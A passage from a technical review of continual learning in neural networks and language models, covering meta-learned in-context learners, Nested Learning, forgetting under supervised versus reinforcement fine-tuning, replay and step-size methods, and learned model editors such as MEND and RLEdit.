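| MNIST 5–9 | 26.5, 56.5 | 64.5, 33.7 | 82.2, 44.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.6, 36.1 | 64.3, 31.2 | 78.9, 30.1 |

With the two-task loss, learning CIFAR-10 even improved accuracy on the digits learned first. But the same network reached only 33.7% on a third task, MNIST 5–9, compared with 63.0% when it learned those digits first. The network without the retention term reached 56.5% on that third task. So on sequences longer than those it was trained on, the two-task learner mostly kept its old knowledge but lost much of its plasticity. Its average over all four tasks was still higher, at 43.9% compared with 30.0% without the retention term, and the three-task loss raised the average to 50.9%.

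Longer sequences also caused forgetting on familiar data. On Omniglot tasks with two classes each, the five-task version scored 92.3% over 5 tasks, 82.0% over 10 and 67.6% over 20, where guessing would score 50%. More examples could also lower accuracy. A version meta-trained with five examples per class scored 74.6% on class-incremental Split MNIST with five examples of each digit, but only 65.5% with fifteen.

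Photographs were harder still. Irie and colleagues put ACL's self-modifying layers on top of a frozen image model pretrained on ImageNet and tested the system on reduced versions of two standard benchmarks, with five tasks and only two classes per task. ACL scored 68.3% on Split CIFAR-100 and 61.5% on a benchmark that combines five datasets. Prompt-based methods, which keep a pretrained model frozen and train small extra inputs for it, score above 80% on the full versions, which have many more classes. Forgetting doesn't fully explain ACL's low scores, because the system got only 67.6% on the fifth two-class CIFAR-100 task even when it learned no other task. Irie and colleagues conclude that in-context continual learning needs meta-training on far more varied data.

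They had also hoped to find new principles that people could use to design algorithms. But their small network has 128 matrices that change with every example, and they found its learned rule very hard to interpret.

### A growing memory or a fixed one

In *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling*, Lee, Son and Kim meta-trained ordinary Transformers in a similar way. A standard Transformer saves a key and a value for every item it processes. To answer a question, it compares a query with the saved keys and combines the values whose keys match best. The outer loss is computed at the end of the list and covers every task, so it includes retention. Unlike ACL's outer loss, it doesn't also test each task right after the network has learned it. The researchers did not try removing the part that rewards retention.

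Lee, Son and Kim argue that a memory that grows with every example is legitimate, though it may resemble replay, because the network consults its internal state instead of the raw data. Zhao and Gong (2024), in *Learning Mamba as a Continual Learner*, object that such a memory amounts to storing the whole dataset. The objection matters for retention because a network that saves every example never has to overwrite anything. It can still fail to find the right entry, but that is easier to solve than fitting all the tasks into a fixed space.

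Lee, Son and Kim also tested linear Transformers, which add each new item to a matrix of fixed size. Zhao and Gong used Mamba, another sequence model with a fixed-size state. It updates the state by

new state = A × old state + B × input,

where the network calculates A and B afresh from each item. A controls how much of the old state survives, and B controls how much of the new item goes in. To make meta-training easier, Zhao and Gong added a second loss that rewards the model for linking each example to earlier examples of the same class. This is partly a hand-designed answer to the question of what to remember, though it plays no part once meta-training is over.

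The table combines both papers' results on lists of 100 tasks with five examples each. The first two columns give the percentage of wrong answers for new classes, and the third gives the average squared error in reconstructing sine waves.

| Learner | Memory | Chinese characters | Celebrity faces | Sine waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OML | Fixed | 6.8 | 54.5 | 0.0498 |
| GeMCL | One entry per class | 0.8 | 44.4 | – |
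| Linear Transformer | Fixed | 2.3 | 45.3 | 0.0139 |
| Mamba | Fixed | 0.9 | 40.1 | 0.0054 |
| Transformer | Grows with every example | 1.0 | 39.5 | 0.0031 |

The sequence models clearly beat OML, and Mamba did almost as well as the standard Transformer with a memory that doesn't grow. On the characters, GeMCL's simple averages did as well as either. Meta-training was also several times faster for the Transformers than for the methods that learn by gradient descent, because a Transformer can process a whole list in parallel and the outer loop needs no second derivatives.

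These results depend on large meta-training collections. The Chinese character dataset has over 7,000 classes and the face dataset has 100,000. When Lee, Son and Kim used only 60 classes of CIFAR-100, the linear Transformer misclassified 0.1% of images from its meta-training classes and 83.4% from new ones, which is extreme meta-overfitting. On Omniglot, which has an intermediate number of classes, the standard Transformer misclassified 13.7% of images in lists of 20 characters, OML 24.8% and the linear Transformer 36.0%. A network trained jointly on the same 20 characters, without meta-training, misclassified 35.0%. Joint training doesn't set an upper limit on accuracy in such tests, because the meta-trained learners have seen much more data.

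With pretrained image features and sequences of 20 tasks, the differences between methods shrink. On CIFAR-100, Zhao and Gong report accuracies of 67.1% for Mamba, 64.4% for OML and 62.7% for the Transformer. A learned update rule therefore isn't always better than gradient descent on good features.

Mamba also did better on lists unlike those in meta-training. Its accuracy fell by only about 10% when the number of examples per task rose from 5 to 50, whereas both kinds of Transformer got much worse. In another experiment, the models learned from five styles of picture, such as paintings and photographs, and were then tested on a sixth. On quick drawings, the hardest style, Mamba scored 55.6%, the Transformer 50.2% and the linear Transformer 30.7%.

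### Forgetting within a language model's context

Language models learn from examples in their prompts without meta-training on continual learning. Irie and colleagues suggest that ordinary text may already contain something like ACL's third term. For instance, when a book returns to an earlier subject, a model can predict the text better if it still uses information from the earlier chapters.

This was not enough in at least one small model. In *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, Li, Ding and Hu (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, examples of one task followed by examples of another, without changing its weights. Task A was to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, and task B was to sort news stories into four topics. Accuracies are in per cent.

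| Examples per task | A alone | A after B | B alone | B after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4 | 47.2 | 73.6 | 58.0 |
| 3 | 93.8 | 46.8 | 70.2 | 63.0 |
| 5 | 94.8 | 49.6 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
| 19 | 92.2 | 53.6 | 66.8 | 68.4 |

After the news examples, the model judged sentences at about chance accuracy. More examples stopped the sentence task from hurting performance on the news task, but barely improved sentence judging. The model can't have erased the sentence examples, since they were still in the prompt, so the failure lies in how it used them. It may have kept answering with news topics, and accuracy alone can't distinguish that from losing the ability to judge sentences.

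Li and colleagues explain such interference with a simplified model of attention that weights all earlier examples equally. Suppose the rule in task A is y = 2x and the rule in task B is y = 0. With many examples of each, the model averages the two rules and predicts y = x for both tasks. More examples reduce the noise in this average but don't change the average, so some of the error remains.

They also conclude that later tasks cause more forgetting when they resemble earlier ones. Their formula doesn't support this in the simplest case, where task B has exactly the same rule as task A. The average then stays at y = 2x, and the model forgets nothing. A real Transformer can also give relevant examples more weight, and meta-training on the right loss teaches it to do this.

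*When Context Sticks* (2026) reports a similar effect in networks that learn mathematical functions from examples in their context, when those examples switch from one function to another. For a fixed number of examples of the second function, more examples of the first made predictions worse. More examples of the second helped the network recover. A network trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones also adapted much better to a switch from linear to quadratic than to the reverse, so forgetting in the weights added to the interference within the context.

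What a model retains from its prompt is usually temporary. Hou and colleagues judge whether a model has learned something after deployment mainly by whether the change lasts, because most of the computation it does for a query leaves the system unchanged afterwards.

### Nested Learning

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to move knowledge from the context into longer-lasting memory. It compares today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past and the present moment but can't form new long-term memories.

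Behrouz and colleagues propose treating a model and its training as nested learning processes, each with its own data and speed. In a standard Transformer, attention adapts to every new token, while the other layers never change after training. The researchers add speeds in between with a continuum memory system, a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slow ones keep knowledge for longer. If a fast block forgets something, a slower one may still hold it and help restore it.

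They combine this system with a self-modifying memory in an architecture called Hope. The self-modifying memory is closely related to the one in ACL. It generates its own keys, targets and step sizes, and a factor that controls how quickly old contents fade. The outer loop learns the memory's starting state.

The paper's experiments on continual learning test the continuum memory but not the self-modifying part. The researchers took Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, kept their ordinary attention, made the other layers update at several speeds, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens of text. The models learned to classify customer requests and encyclopedia entries, with 70 to 150 classes introduced over time. They did better than EWC, in-context learning with the same extra training, and a method that uses a separate classifier.

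The most direct test of retention had the model translate Manchu and Kalamang into English. Ordinary in-context learning worked fairly well when the model was given each language separately. When it learned both in sequence, its performance fell almost to what it could do from pretraining alone. Each added level of memory reduced this drop, and with three extra levels the model almost matched its in-context results on the separate languages. This is good evidence that updating memory at several speeds can protect recent knowledge, at least over a sequence of two tasks.

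Behrouz and colleagues tested the full Hope architecture on language modelling, reasoning and long documents. Removing the continuum memory lowered average accuracy on the reasoning tests from 58.1% to 57.3%, but this drop is weak evidence about forgetting. In one test that required finding several pieces of information in a 16,000-token text, Hope scored 14.8%, compared with 8.2% for the best-known earlier model of its type and 61.4% for a standard Transformer, which keeps the whole text available.

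The experiments also leave open whether the outer objective contributed to retention. The models trained on ordinary text, without a loss that tests an old task after a new one, so any retention came mainly from the update speeds, which people chose. In this respect, Nested Learning is closer to hand-designed protection than its language of learned learning suggests. An obvious next experiment is to train the same architecture with ACL's third term. The researchers write that forgetting "is not 'solved' in general" and regard it as a natural result of compressing knowledge into limited space.

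Later work has taken up separate parts of the proposal. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying part to image models. It leaves out the continuum memory, which was behind the continual-learning results and would have required choosing another learning objective. The self-modifying updates were unstable on images until the researchers limited the step sizes. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) uses the name "continuum memory" for two stores of earlier prompts and responses, one for recent material and one for frequent or important material. In a test with 310 prompts, the system found a usable stored response 47.7% of the time. Stores like these can save computation, but they don't change the model's weights, so they don't show whether a network can learn to retain old skills.

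## Forgetting when language models are fine-tuned

Language models are usually given lasting new skills by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Most practical continual learning now takes this form. Except in learned editors and a few meta-trained models, no outer loop optimises for retention, so retention has to depend on other factors.

A language model has too many abilities to list, unlike a network trained on the five tasks of Split MNIST, and the companies that train these models rarely release the original training text. Researchers therefore give the model some standard tests before and after fine-tuning, and treat a fall in the average score as forgetting. They disagree about whether the main cause is the source of the new training text, the size of the training steps, or the absence of old data.

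### Reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce answers from another source, such as a human expert or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL therefore uses on-policy data, meaning text the model produces during training.

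Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared SFT and RL on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. For SFT, they used correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For RL, they used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. Each model learned to follow detailed instructions, answer general-knowledge questions, or combine given numbers into an equation with a given result. The researchers then tested it on the other two tasks, on mathematics problems and on two safety tests. Each entry below gives the gain on the new task, then the average drop on the other tests, in points.

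| Model and method | Instructions | General knowledge | Number puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2, 27.8 | 11.1, 38.5 | 25.5, 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4, 3.4 | 14.6, −0.2 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2, 5.6 | 9.4, 14.6 | 10.4, 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0, 0.2 | 8.4, 0.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning (RL) in every comparison, including those where the model learned less from SFT. After SFT on the number puzzles, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on a conversation benchmark fell from 41.6% to zero. After RL on the same puzzles, it was 42.0%.

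In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) also found that as accuracy on a new task rose, scores on older tests barely changed with reinforcement learning (RL) but fell with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This held for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, and for a robot-control model trained to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between new and old tasks.

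Both groups then looked for the part of RL that reduces forgetting. RL training often includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but Chen and colleagues found that removing it mattered only when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group. Models trained with it usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot about as little. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether training on incorrect answers explains RL's advantage. An on-policy method that used only the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that used other models' correct and incorrect answers behaved like SFT. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether incorrect ones were included.

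The model's own answers also have to be fairly recent. When Chen and colleagues trained models on correct answers that the models had written before training began, forgetting was still severe. The smallest Llama model dropped 34.6 points on other tests after training on general knowledge this way. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the questions, SFT reached its usual accuracy with little or no forgetting. This takes much less computation than generating new answers at every step.

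### Staying close to the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues think on-policy training helps because it changes the model's behaviour no more than the new task requires. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. The divergence is zero when p and q are the same, and grows when q gives a low probability to outputs that are common under p.

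Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are correct. RL can remove A and keep the ratio of B to C, which gives B 75% and C 25%. If the expert answers always use C, SFT trains the model to answer C 100% of the time. Both models are now always right, but KL(new ‖ old) is log 2.5, or about 0.9, after RL and log 10, or about 2.3, after SFT. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions and with rewards of 0 or 1, RL without a drift penalty converges to the fully correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the old one.

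They also found that the KL divergence between the old and new models, KL(old ‖ new), measured on the new task's inputs, predicts forgetting on old tasks. In a small experiment, they trained a network to recognise clothing and to label digits as even or odd, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across RL and SFT, compared with 34% for the total change in the weights and 58% for the change weighted by Fisher information, which is roughly what EWC penalises. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

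The most convincing evidence came from the digit experiment, where the researchers could calculate which correct labels required the least divergence from the original network. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. On-policy data therefore seems to be one way to keep the divergence small, and other ways can work as well or better.

Divergence on the new task can't always predict forgetting, though. In the two-weight network, every solution to B changes the answer on B's input from 1 to 0. The weights (0, 1) and (0, 2) therefore have the same divergence on B, although one gets A wrong and the other gets it right. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain why a larger divergence on a new task harms old ones. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation. When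 their smallest Llama model learned general knowledge, training on the larger model's answers caused more divergence but less forgetting than training on its own early answers.

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on an ideal model that can do both the old and new tasks. SFT minimises KL(ideal ‖ model), which penalises the model for missing anything the ideal model would write, while RL minimises KL(model ‖ ideal), which penalises it for writing things the ideal model would not. RL might seem more likely to cause forgetting, since a model could lose an old skill without writing anything wrong.

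The researchers tested this with bell curves in place of language models. When the model was a single curve that had to move from the old task towards the new one, RL forgot slightly more than SFT, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old task compared with 0.64. When the model had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, RL moved the second curve and left the first almost unchanged, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. The researchers consider the second case closer to a language model, which already has many separate skills. But RL also began to forget when they placed the new task further away, so this explanation doesn't imply that on-policy training is safe for every new task.

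### A model that teaches itself from examples

RL needs some way to score answers, and many datasets contain only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a method that learns from such examples on-policy, called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). It makes use of the model's ability to learn from its prompt. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a question together with an example answer. Another copy, the student, receives only the question and writes its own answer. Training then moves the student's prediction for each token towards the teacher's:

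loss = average over the student's answers of Σ KL(teacher's prediction ‖ student's prediction),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher slowly improves too. SDFT thus moves what the model can do with an example in its prompt into its weights, where it lasts.

This works only if the teacher is accurate and still behaves much like the original model. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems on its own and 100% when it saw an example answer, as the teacher does. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

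Shenfeld and colleagues trained the Qwen model on chemistry, tool use and medical questions, one after another. With SDFT it learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, but with SFT each skill declined once training moved on to the next. SDFT also helped the model learn new facts. After training on material about natural disasters in 2025, the SDFT model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80% for SFT.

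The largest difference came from a model that normally reasons at length before answering. The training data contained medical answers without the reasoning behind them. SFT lowered the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by about 29%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by only about 9%, because the teacher still reasoned as usual.

SDFT did worse than SFT on a model with 3 billion weights, because the model was too weak at learning from its prompt. On chemistry, it beat SFT by four points with 7 billion weights and by seven with 14 billion. It needed about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time. Students also sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text...", which made sense only for a teacher with an example in its prompt. *iSDFT* (2026) describes standard SDFT as the choice that most favours plasticity,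 because the student tries to match the teacher completely. *iSDFT* makes the target adjustable.

The comparison with SFT had a weakness that turned out to be important. For each competing method, the researchers tried several settings and kept the model that scored highest on the new task, without considering how much it had forgotten.

### Choosing settings for retention

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that this way of choosing settings causes much of the forgetting that others blame on SFT. They give every fine-tuned model two scores:

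gain = new-task accuracy after training − new-task accuracy before

retention = average accuracy on old tests after training − the same average before.

A negative retention score means the model has forgotten something. The researchers select the settings with the highest sum of gain and retention on validation data, which they keep separate from the final tests where possible. The main settings are the learning rate (the step size) and the batch size (the number of examples used for each update).

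The clearest example uses the same tool-use task and Qwen model as the SDFT experiments. With the settings that gave the highest score on the new task, SFT reached 67.35% on tool use, but its score on tests of old abilities fell from 64.97% to 54.26%. With a step size one-fifth as large and batches of 16 examples instead of 64, it scored 66.32% on tool use and 63.54% on the old tests. The tool-use score was 1.03 points lower, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and the old-test score was about 9.3 points higher. SDFT scored 67.35% on tool use and 64.39% on the old tests, where it beat the retuned SFT by less than a point.

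Joshi and colleagues also reran four of the comparisons between SFT and RL from *Retaining by Doing*. Each entry gives the gain and then the retention, both in points.

| Model and new task | SFT, usual settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 9.3, −33.0 | 12.1, +0.6 | 12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | 22.6, −25.9 | 18.2, −1.6 | 21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 4.3, −24.0 | 6.2, −2.7 | 8.7, −0.1 |
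| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.3, −20.8 | 24.6, −3.9 | 21.6, −0.3 |

Retuning removed most of the forgetting in all four cases and also increased the gain in both general-knowledge cases. The smaller model still retained more with RL. The "usual settings" come from Chen and colleagues' released code, which uses a step size of 0.00005 for the larger model, while their paper gives 0.000005. The rerun may not match the original exactly, though it shows a similar amount of forgetting.

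Chen and colleagues had tried a smaller step size and found that it reduced forgetting but left the model worse at the new task, even after more passes through the data. Smaller batches may explain the different result. Cutting the batch from 128 examples to 16 gives eight times as many updates per pass, so the model can still learn the task in small steps.

SDFT also benefits from carefully chosen settings, so Joshi and colleagues tuned both methods to maximize the sum of gain and retention. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a third new task, questions from the American bar exam, and tested it on nine kinds of old ability.

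| New task | SFT gain | SFT retention | SDFT gain | SDFT retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | −1.4 | 37.0 | −3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | −2.8 | 28.5 | −2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | −9.9 | 26.7 | −5.4 |

SFT was competitive with SDFT on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT was better on the bar exam. When losses on old abilities were limited to three points, SDFT gained 18.5 points there and SFT gained 7.3. SDFT could also use a wider range of step sizes before forgetting became severe. Tests on a model with 14 billion weights gave broadly similar results. On-policy data therefore isn't necessary for good retention, but it helps when a new task is hard to learn in small steps.

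This method accounts for retention when choosing the training settings. Each training run is an inner loop, and an outer loop chooses the step size and batch size to maximize the sum of gain and retention. The researchers try the possible settings instead of calculating a gradient. SFT itself still does nothing to preserve old abilities, much like gradient descent inside OML. The search has to start again for each new task, and the best step size for SFT was 2.5 times as large on the bar exam as on tool use.

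Trying every combination took 21 settings for SFT and 42 for SDFT, each with three training runs. A simpler search, which lowers the step size when the model forgets too much and raises it otherwise, needed only four settings for SFT. It found the best choice on two tasks and came within 2.7 points on the third. Three validation tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choices as all nine. Testing the old abilities is still necessary, because neither the distance the weights had moved nor the training loss distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the rest.

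These results weaken the case against SFT in *Retaining by Doing* and the SDFT paper more than the case in *RL's Razor*. *RL's Razor* compared the best trade-offs across dozens of settings and still found that SFT forgot more, and Joshi and colleagues didn't rerun that comparison. Their results also fit the idea that forgetting depends on how far the model's behaviour moves from the original, since smaller steps may keep it closer.

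The model's ability to write free-form answers declined most. At the largest step size, scores on tests of code, mathematics, instruction following and safety fell by about 20 to 49 points, while multiple-choice scores fell by 3 to 8. Some of the knowledge may therefore have survived in a form the model no longer used, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments on recoverable forgetting.

### Replay from the model's own memory

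Choosing settings by validation can reject a model that has forgotten, but unlike replay, it gives training no information about old abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the replay loss an adjustable weight and compares two versions of it. The first is the ordinary next-token prediction loss on old text. The second is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on that text, which requires a frozen copy of the original. The divergence works like learning without forgetting, except that it compares the two models on old inputs instead of new ones. Using old inputs is enough to solve the two-weight problem, because on A's input the divergence equals A's loss.

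Language models can also generate the old text themselves. In one experiment, a tiny model learned to add, then to reverse digits, sort them and do a second kind of addition. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks. The model forgot nothing, even without stored examples. In a larger test, a model with 205 million weights learned from general web text and then from mathematics. The divergence penalty reduced forgetting the most, and generated text worked about as well as real text.

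The researchers then fine-tuned a version of Llama with 1 billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Llama's original training text is not public, but when the researchers gave the model only the marker that opens a text, it wrote passages resembling that data, such as the beginnings of articles and computer programs. With a divergence penalty on these passages, the model learned Verilog with almost no forgetting on tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on public training data from another model, OLMo.

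Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay. The researchers suggest that the text was unfamiliar to the model, so learning it was another new task. A divergence penalty only requires the model's predictions to stay the same, so the choice of text matters less.

Replay can't help when the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights on English and then on Spanish. One that had seen 20 tokens per weight could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. One that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. This could matter in practice because developers often train small models on very large amounts of text to make them cheaper to use.

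In the same experiments, smaller steps reduced forgetting, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, halving the step size doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. Replay allowed large steps without much forgetting, so training finished sooner. Most of these experiments used models with 46 million weights or fewer, and only the Verilog test used a model with a billion.

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, asked whether generated replay also protects abilities it doesn't cover. They wrote short descriptions of four kinds of task, including general knowledge and school mathematics, and had a frozen Qwen model generate questions and answers for them. They mixed these with the new training examples, then tested the model on four other kinds of task.

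When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to identify the position a text takes on an issue, plain supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on those other tasks by 4.3 points. With replay of one task, accuracy still fell by 4.0 points. Replaying generated examples of all four tasks raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and replaying real examples raised it by 0.9. Accuracy on the new task rose by about 28 points in every case. Replay can therefore protect some abilities that it doesn't rehearse, if it covers a broad enough range of tasks.

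Cho and colleagues also let the model choose which two of the four tasks to rehearse. When the 4-billion-weight model had information about the coming medical questions, its choices preserved 95.7% of previously correct answers on the other tasks, compared with 92.9% for random choices. Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights did no better than random choices. In a separate test with a fixed number of examples, replacing some medical questions with replayed examples reduced the largest drop on another task from 1.6 points to 0.7, but also the medical gain from 1.2 points to 0.5.

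Their preferred measure, the share of originally correct answers that remain correct, also detects losses that average accuracy misses when new correct answers offset them. After one fine-tuning run, 3.56% of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Accuracy rose by 0.05 points, so the retention score that Joshi and colleagues use would have shown no forgetting.

### Smaller steps when the loss is high

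Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, change the step size during training. They prove that, for plain gradient descent on a network with bounded inputs and weights, one step can raise the loss on old tasks by at most

C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L,

where η is the step size, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A high loss produces a large gradient, which can move the weights further. Their method, FINCH, therefore sets

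η = base step size / √(recent average of L),

with an upper limit. If the average loss falls from 4 to 1, the step size doubles. Unlike La-MAML, which learns its step sizes from stored examples, FINCH uses a fixed formula and needs no old data.

The tests covered two models and three kinds of new material: facts about 200 fictional authors, chemistry questions, and instructions in Galician, a language with little training text. For the fictional authors, the table shows accuracy on the new task in per cent and the average change on four older tests in points.

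| Method | Qwen 4B, new task | Qwen 4B, older tests | Llama 8B, new task | Llama 8B, older tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5 | – | 52.8 | – |
| SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| SFT with a small fixed step size | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Equal pull towards the old weights | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Across all six combinations of model and material, scores on older tests changed by a total of −61.9 points with SFT and −3.9 with FINCH, which gives the reported 93% average reduction in forgetting. FINCH also did less damage to truthfulness. On a test of common misconceptions, the Qwen model lost 13.9 points after SFT on the fictional authors and 2.6 after FINCH.

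Prashant and colleagues chose the settings for SFT by its score on the new task, so the 93% doesn't show how FINCH compares with SFT tuned for retention. Their test of SFT with a small fixed step size is only a partial check. That version retained old abilities well but learned 14 to 18 points less than ordinary SFT, a much larger shortfall than in the tool-use example. New facts may need larger changes to the model than new skills do, or this version of SFT may have needed smaller batches and more updates.

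The formula also bounds only the harm a single step could do to old tasks, and the bound for a whole run grows with the number of steps. In the two-weight network, FINCH would change only how fast the network forgets A. Any benefit in a large network must come from the path training takes among the many possible solutions, or from stopping before old abilities suffer. The experiments suggest the benefit is real, but the theory doesn't explain why it is so large.

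### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what someone must have before training starts.

| Method | Old data | Old model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | None | Only for an optional drift penalty | A way to score answers |
| SDFT | None | Provides the first teacher | Example answers and a model that learns well from its prompt |
| SFT tuned for retention | Tests of old abilities | Only its test scores | Several training runs |
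| Replay with a divergence penalty | Real, similar or generated text | A frozen copy during training | Extra computation at each step |
| Generated replay of chosen tasks | Descriptions of old tasks | A copy to generate examples | A broad choice of tasks |
| FINCH | None | None | A well-chosen base step size |

A company that fine-tunes its own model usually has the weights, the original training data and a frozen copy of the model. Someone who downloads an open model has its weights but rarely its training data, so they can replay text that the model generates but usually not the original data. A customer who can only send examples to a company's fine-tuning service may not have access even to a frozen copy, but can still test the result and, where the service allows it, change the step size.

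Methods that train without old data may still need tests on old tasks to choose their settings. Joshi and colleagues found that choosing SDFT's settings by the new task alone lowered retention on the bar exam by a further 3.1 points and added 0.1 points of gain on the new task. A small set of old-task tests is therefore useful with any of these methods, and it makes plain SFT a much stronger baseline. None of these studies compared SFT tuned for retention with both FINCH and replay under a divergence penalty on the same tasks, so it isn't yet clear how much either adds once the step size and batch size are well chosen.

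## Outer objectives for language models: edits, new knowledge and lasting safety training

Researchers use an outer loop to improve how a language model behaves after a later update. Some train an editor that corrects single facts in the model without disturbing the rest. Others prepare a model so that updating it on new documents changes it in useful ways. Safety researchers try to make a model's safeguards survive further training by others.

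### Learning to edit one fact

A language model trained in 2019 may still name Theresa May as the UK's prime minister. Fine-tuning on the one corrected answer tends to overfit, so the model may fail to apply the correction when the question is reworded, or may change its answers to unrelated questions. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, a method that trains small networks to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a better update.

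For a layer with a d × d matrix of weights, the gradient has d² entries, or 100 million when d is 10,000. A network that took them all as input would be far too large. But for a single token, the gradient is always the outer product of two lists of numbers:

gradient = δ ⊗ u,

where u is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. MEND's network takes u and δ and returns adjusted versions, ũ and δ̃. The edit is then

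new W = W − α × (δ̃ ⊗ ũ),

where α is a learned step size for the layer. If the correction has several tokens, MEND adds up their updates.

To train the editor, Mitchell and colleagues apply an edit and measure the edited model's loss:

loss = c × [−log p_edited(new answer | rephrased question)] + KL(p_original ‖ p_edited).

The first term rewards the model for giving the new answer to a rephrased question, such as "Who is the UK PM?". The second rewards retention by comparing the two models' predictions on an unrelated question, such as which team Messi plays for. The constant c is 0.1. Together, the terms form an outer objective with an inner loop of one step. Training changes only the editor's weights, so it needs no second derivatives.

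If the edit is B's example in the two-weight network, an editor that has learned to preserve A's answer could replace the input (1, 0) with (1, −1). A step of size 1 would then move the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 2), which lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount. Vuorio and colleagues' learned rule couldn't reliably make this change.

On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, MEND's edits succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 80% for fine-tuning, and did about a quarter as much damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. On a larger question-answering model, the success rates were nearly equal, at 89% and 87%. MEND's edits sometimes changed answers that they should have left alone. After one correction to the name of Mexico's president, the model gave the same name for the vice president.

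MEND's success rate also fell when it made many edits at once. On a small model, the rate was 98% for one edit, 89% for 25 and 67% for 125.

### Thousands of edits in a row

Facts keep changing, so a deployed model needs edits one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes how popular editing methods fail as these edits accumulate. At first the model slowly loses earlier edits and gets worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly loses all coherence and can no longer be edited.

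Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, put the limit for learned editors at about 100 edits, compared with up to 5,000 for the best hand-designed editors. They attribute this to how the editor is trained. It learns from the gradients of one fixed model, but every edit changes the model, so the editor soon has to work with weights unlike those used in its training.

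Their method, RLEdit, trains the editor on whole sequences of edits. After each edit it calculates

loss = E(current edit) + Σ μ^age × E(earlier edit) + η × (size of the update)²,

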